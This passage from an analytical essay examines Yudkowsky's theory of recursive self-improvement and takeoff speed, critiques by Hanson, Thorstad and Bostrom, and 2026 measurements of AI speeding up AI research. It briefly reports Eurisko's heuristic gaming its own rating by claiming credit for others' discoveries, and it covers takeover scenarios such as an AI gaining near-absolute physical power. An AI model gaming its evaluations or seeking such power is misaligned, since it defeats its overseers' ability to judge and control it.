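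He also suggested that a project might put all its hardware into one AI, since one human is far more capable than six chimpanzees. AI companies have instead run many AIs at once. Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform.

### Ladders, dominoes and chain reactions

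Even with all these advantages, an AI might run out of improvements. Yudkowsky's "ladder question" is whether an AI that has made every improvement it can see has become intelligent enough to see a new set. If so, it can climb to the next rung and repeat the process. If not, it has to wait for its programmers. He also compares improvements to dominoes, where the effect of pushing one over depends on how the others have been arranged.

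A short calculation, which is not in LOGI, makes the point more exact. Suppose that each improvement triggers k further improvements of equal size. The total effect of one improvement by the programmers, including the improvement itself, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), when k is less than 1

The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. It has no limit when k is 1 or more. A slightly better self-improver may therefore gain very little if k is low, but an enormous amount if k is close to 1.

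Yudkowsky used the same idea in his 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of further splits that each split causes. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought the first nuclear reactor to a k of 1.0006, and the reaction doubled in intensity about every two minutes. With a k of 0.9994, it would have died away. Yudkowsky argued that an equally small difference could separate an AI that stalls from one that keeps improving.

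Fermi's team, however, took measurements as they built the reactor and could predict when k would pass 1. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. In LOGI, Yudkowsky admitted that he had "no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is located".

The value of k can also change. An AI will probably make the easiest improvements first and find later ones harder. If k starts at 1.2 but falls by 10% with each round, the chain ends after a total of about eight improvements. To keep improving, the AI has to discover new improvements at least as fast as it uses up the old ones. Yudkowsky explained why this might happen but didn't estimate either rate.

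### Eurisko

Eurisko is the hard case for the theory because it could modify its own methods and still stalled. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written AM, which used a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to search for interesting mathematical ideas. AM slowed down as it moved away from the subjects its heuristics suited. In Eurisko, Lenat let the heuristics work on one another as well as on the problem.

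Eurisko had one striking success, in the space wargame Traveller. Lenat used it to design a fleet that won a national tournament in 1981, and he won again the next year under changed rules. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko 40%, since he had regularly reviewed its results and removed heuristics he thought were bad. Left alone, the program could go badly wrong. One heuristic earned a high rating just by adding its own name to the list of those responsible for other valuable discoveries. Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand.

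Yudkowsky admired Eurisko and complained that other researchers had hardly reused its design, although he granted that the reported results "may have been mildly exaggerated". He guessed that they ignored it because Lenat hadn't released the source code and the system was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Eurisko failed to keep improving when Lenat himself worked on it.

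The heuristics that Eurisko found didn't make it good enough at finding the next ones. LOGI offers the explanation that Eurisko lacked general intelligence, but this would fit any program that stops improving. Yudkowsky gave no way to tell beforehand how much intelligence a program would need, so Eurisko's failure is consistent with his theory but isn't much of a test of it.

### The epochs, and AI in 2026

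Yudkowsky expected people and AI to share the work for a long time, and he divided this period into four epochs:

1. The AI can do no more than an optimizing compiler, and contributes no design improvements.
2. The AI understands and improves a few components, but doesn't noticeably speed up the project.
3. The AI does a significant part of the work, but overall progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity.
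4. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvements, but the programmers are better at it or have more time.

The AI would next equal the programmers' contribution and then exceed it. Yudkowsky left these steps off the list at first because AI researchers considered the subject taboo.

By these definitions, the leading AI companies in late 2026 are in the third epoch, and in the fourth for some kinds of work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

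Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from start to finish after a person sets the goal. The person still supervises and makes the final decisions. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) repeats Anthropic's example of a data pipeline that fails overnight. An engineer gives Claude the error report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes up what it did.

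The 26% is a rough figure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew up about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and used another of its own Claude models to rate the degree of automation. The company admitted that the boundary between collaborating and leading is partly subjective.

OpenAI measured how often its agents finish research tasks without help and published the results in November, in the second of two posts titled *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but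 only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. In the first post, from September, OpenAI stated that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

This division of labor is close to Yudkowsky's third epoch. But agents can sometimes do better than researchers when people have defined the problem. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the problem of using a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

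AI companies' research also seems to be speeding up as a result. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speedup to help from AI. METR's estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this because, at Anthropic's request, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative.

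These findings suggest that improvements in AI trigger more improvements. They don't show whether k is above or below 1, because people and new hardware still contribute to every round.

Today's models also don't improve themselves the way Yudkowsky had in mind, by rewriting their own code. Claude mostly helps Anthropic train its successors by writing training code and running experiments. This is closer to I. J. Good's machine, which designs better machines, than to a program that edits itself.

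The process can still be strong self-improvement, since each smarter model helps make the next. Something like self-encapsulation is possible too, because a new model can improve the training code that an older one wrote. But a program that edits its own code can use the change immediately, whereas a change to the training code doesn't affect a model's abilities until somebody pays for another training run.

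## Why AI was not expected to stop at human level

Near the end of LOGI, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to an AI that became roughly as intelligent as a person. He expected it to pass through the human range without staying there long, and he gave four reasons:

1. If people can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI can master the programming problem they solved in building it.
2. Nothing suggests that human intelligence is a natural limit.
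3. AIs differ from people in speed, hardware and mix of abilities, so they are unlikely to settle at a human balance.
4. A mind that improves itself need not keep to the pace of human culture or evolution, where the improver stays the same.

The argument applies only if people can build a general intelligence, and Yudkowsky allowed that some unknown barrier might stop them. He also thought AI wouldn't spend an "extended period" at the human level but never defined that period, so his conclusion counts more clearly against a plateau of fifty years than against one of five.

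### Whether an AI could do its builders' work

Yudkowsky thought it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to insist that a human-equivalent AI could never learn to improve its own source code, when people had already learned to do so. He also doubted that an AI would have to match people in everything before it could improve itself. Optimizing compilers already write most low-level code better than programmers do because they are fast and never get bored, and a more advanced AI could apply the same effort to larger parts of its design.

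"Human-equivalent" can mean equal to one person or equal to everyone who contributed to building the AI. An AI as capable as one programmer wouldn't match the team that built it, let alone the chipmakers and earlier researchers the team relied on. Robin Hanson raised a related objection in the 2008 debate, arguing that progress comes from many innovations spread across an economy and traded between firms, so a single AI is unlikely to get far ahead. He also thought that a mind's power depends mostly on its accumulated knowledge, which even a cleverly designed AI would have to acquire, and he defended Lenat's Cyc for that reason.

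In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky agreed that knowledge spreads between countries. He wrote that China's economy was growing by about 8% a year, compared with 3% for Australia's, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. But human ancestors kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees. AI projects could resemble either case, depending on how easily they can share improvements. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead, though he admitted that the success of open-source chess programs had made him take Hanson's view more seriously.

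Hanson's objection doesn't imply that AI would plateau at human level. He expected the world economy to double every week to every month after the next great economic transition, compared with about every fifteen years at the time. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one AI could take off alone.

### Human intelligence as a limit

Yudkowsky used evolution to argue against a natural limit at human level. Intelligence increased among our ancestors until one species reached the minimum needed for rapid cultural growth and, eventually, science. People observe intelligence at this level because they are the first animals able to ask about it, and they would do so whether or not evolution could have gone further. AI would stall at exactly this level only if every way of improving it stopped working at the same point, which he considered too great a coincidence. Even if evolution had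 reached the limit of what it could do with neurons, the same limit wouldn't necessarily apply to programmers working with transistors.

Max More, whose criticism had prompted CaTAI, had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he wrote that an immediate move from there to drastically superintelligent machines "seems to me doubtful". Yudkowsky quotes this in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998) and then strengthens the objection. He notes that all people have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might mark a universal bottleneck. Since every known thinker had stopped at that level, he argues, it would be reasonable to guess that AI would stop there too.

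Yudkowsky replied that a brain can't redesign itself, because genes fix its basic architecture, so human experience is weak evidence about a system that can. People are also a single species with nearly identical genes, so their similarity counts more as one observation than as billions.

Yudkowsky did admit in 1998 that a shortage of computing power could hold an AI at the human level. He considered two possibilities:

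- A crude seed AI might need a hundred times the brain's computing power. If it later became as efficient as a brain, human-level thinking would take up only 1% of its hardware, and it could use the rest to go much further.
- Programmers might instead write code more efficient than the brain's, so that the AI reached human-equivalent ability with a tenth of the brain's power. It would then have no spare hardware, and could be stuck through two or three more doublings of computing power.

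At one doubling every 18 months, the delay in the second case would be three to four and a half years. Yudkowsky put the upper limit at ten years. LOGI gives no such estimate, but its argument does not rule out such a delay.

Yudkowsky later added evidence from the pace of evolution, which took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans. If engineers needed eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they then needed another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. But he acknowledged that natural selection for intelligence may have grown stronger over time, in which case the later stage involved more work than its short duration suggests.

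The argument from coincidence is weaker if something ties AI to the human level. Language models are tied to it because they first learn to predict text that people wrote, so their progress could slow once they have learned most of what they can from that text. Developers now also train them on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. A model can find better solutions to these problems than any in the text it was trained on, so human performance is no longer an obvious stopping point.

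### Uneven abilities

Yudkowsky called human-equivalent AI a "chimera", meaning both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid. He thought an AI might remain well below human intelligence or well above it, but he saw no reason for it to have the particular balance of skills that evolution gave people. Even an "infrahuman" AI, his term for a mind broadly like ours but substantially inferior, could be better than humans in a few areas.

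Current models are unbalanced. As the earlier example of Claude's work on training code showed, a model can far outperform skilled researchers at one task and still have poor judgment about which goals to pursue. Models also improve unevenly. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability accelerated in 2024, but an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems, rose at a steady rate throughout. Models attempting these problems get only five tries to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggested that developers hadn't focused their recent training on working under such restrictions.

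This supports Yudkowsky's claim about the mix of abilities but makes his conclusion harder to apply. An AI with uneven abilities enters the human range when its first important ability matches ours and leaves it when the last one does. These events could be decades apart even if each ability passes the human level quickly. LOGI gives a good reason to expect that no AI will be human-equivalent at everything, but a much weaker reason to expect a short transition.

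### Diminishing returns

The claim that self-improvement can break from earlier rates of growth relies on strong self-improvement, and Yudkowsky had no natural example of it. Hanson objected to this kind of reasoning in 2008, arguing that people should test new abstractions on familiar cases before using them to predict unfamiliar ones. He preferred to extrapolate from earlier changes in the rate of growth, such as those that came with farming and industry.

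Yudkowsky answered with an example from economics. In the 1960s, economists thought governments could accept higher inflation in return for lower unemployment. When the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit this tradeoff, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the tradeoff changed. He thought trends in technology would be just as unreliable once AI was doing the research, because those trends come from the work of human brains, which haven't changed.

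The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) more directly disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance.

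Yudkowsky had himself described an extreme version of this objection, in which the return on work is only the natural logarithm of the amount invested. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.908 units. If it reinvests the gain, its next return is the logarithm of 1,006.908, which is only about 6.915, so the explosion fizzles out.

Thorstad's chip example is less damaging than it first appears. Ideas did get harder to find, but an 18-fold increase in researchers is only about four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort, progress would have sped up. Better chips didn't do that, because people still had to design the next ones. AI might add to the research effort in this way if it could do the research itself and didn't have to wait for experiments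 or new hardware. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks therefore matters more than his point that ideas get harder to find.

### Hard and soft takeoff

Yudkowsky did not know where open-ended self-improvement would begin, and he admitted in LOGI that he had no idea how fast progress would be after that. LOGI therefore does not predict whether the rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater intelligence would be very fast (a hard takeoff) or gradual (a soft takeoff).

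Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in his 1998 reply to More, where he predicted "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards". He thought a seed AI would probably get stuck until it understood its own architecture. It would then jump from below the human level to well above it, and stop only when it was intelligent enough to create nanotechnology.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) introduced hard takeoff as a "conservative" assumption for safety planning. Yudkowsky compared this to planning a toll bridge, where it's conservative to assume half the expected traffic when estimating revenue, but ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, when deciding how strong to make the bridge. Similarly, a cautious forecaster would expect AI to take months or years to surpass people, while a cautious safety designer would prepare for superintelligence within weeks or hours.

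A few pages after making this planning assumption, Yudkowsky wrote that he considered an "ultrarapid takeoff" the most likely outcome. In that case, the first self-modifying AI to surpass people would have the potential for nearly absolute physical power over the world. He referred readers to GISAI for the background and quoted its statement that the purpose of transhuman AI was to create a "Transition Guide", an AI that would develop nanotechnology safely and see humanity through the Singularity.

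LOGI, released ten months later, contains no comparable timescale. Yudkowsky doesn't mention having changed his mind, so he may have left it out because he was writing for an academic collection.

### What later arguments kept

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky still argued from recursive self-improvement and the comparison with evolution, but no longer relied on the five-level theory of mind. The debate also put more emphasis on whether one AI would pull far ahead of the rest (a local takeoff) or the takeoff would be spread across many, a question LOGI doesn't address.

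*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recast the dispute as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky reused LOGI's phrase "strongly self-improving" and its comparison with an optimizing compiler, but dropped the requirement that an AI rewrite its own code. Writing a successor, building a better chip factory or earning money to rent more servers would also count, so the 2013 version better fits today's AI companies.

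Yudkowsky also guessed where an intelligence explosion might begin, which he had declined to do in LOGI. He thought it would take much more than an improved compiler, but significantly less than a fast AI version of the mathematician John von Neumann working on many problems at once. The AI might then take anywhere from seconds to years to become superintelligent. This range includes both the hard takeoff he described in 2001 and the "months or years" he called slow at the time.

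Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" for a machine that can improve its own architecture, and contrasted it with Alan Turing's proposed "child machine", which would learn within a largely fixed design. As in LOGI, programmers do much of the work early on and the AI takes it over later. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point where the AI's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. Yudkowsky had described the same change in LOGI but hadn't named it.

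Bostrom summarized the speed of a takeoff in one formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. After the crossover, effort grows with the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, it grows even faster. A large enough rise in recalcitrance can cancel the effect, which is Thorstad's objection in other terms.

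Bostrom thought a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, was unlikely. He didn't adopt LOGI's theory of mind, and he treated seed AI as only one of several routes to superintelligence, alongside copying human brains into computers and enhancing people biologically. He also rejected LOGI's optimism about building a seed AI. Much of his book is about how to keep a superintelligent machine from destroying humanity.

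### The speed of AI progress in 2026

By late 2026, researchers had direct evidence about whether AI was speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the change. But Lorica notes that the estimate falls from 2 to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies.

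The result surprised some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding is the most relevant to Thorstad's argument, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

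The speedup may instead come from reasoning models, which companies began releasing in late 2024 and train to work through a problem before answering. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many test results into a single measure of ability, the best models have since gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, that OpenAI had this speedup in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. If AI research assistants had caused a separate acceleration, one might expect progress in the leading models to have sped up twice.

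METR partly agrees, since it attributes most of the current speedup to AI but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the redacted evidence.

If METR is right, AI must have much more than doubled researchers' output. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, works this out with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through both better software and more training compute, so if compute grows at its usual rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the speedup itself is uncertain.

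Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research labor and experiments matter about equally, so the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labor:

software speedup = (labor increase)^α, with α = 1/2

A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about 12 times. The result depends heavily on α, the weight given to labor. If α were one third, the same speedup would take 8 to 27 times as much labor.

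Whether the acceleration continues depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, an r above 1 means each doubling comes sooner than the last, even without new hardware, while an r below 1 means progress continues but slows down. This is a more measurable version of Yudkowsky's question about ladders and dominoes, although published data don't yet show whether r is above or below 1 at the leading companies.

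A second piece of evidence comes from OpenAI, which published measurements of how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted unseen text from the company's own code after pretraining but before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

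In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have accelerated the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. When the company fixed the problem, it could apply the accumulated ideas and a large amount of unused computing power within a few months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others need to rule out. If the explanation is right, the error should return to a slower decline once OpenAI has used up the backlog.
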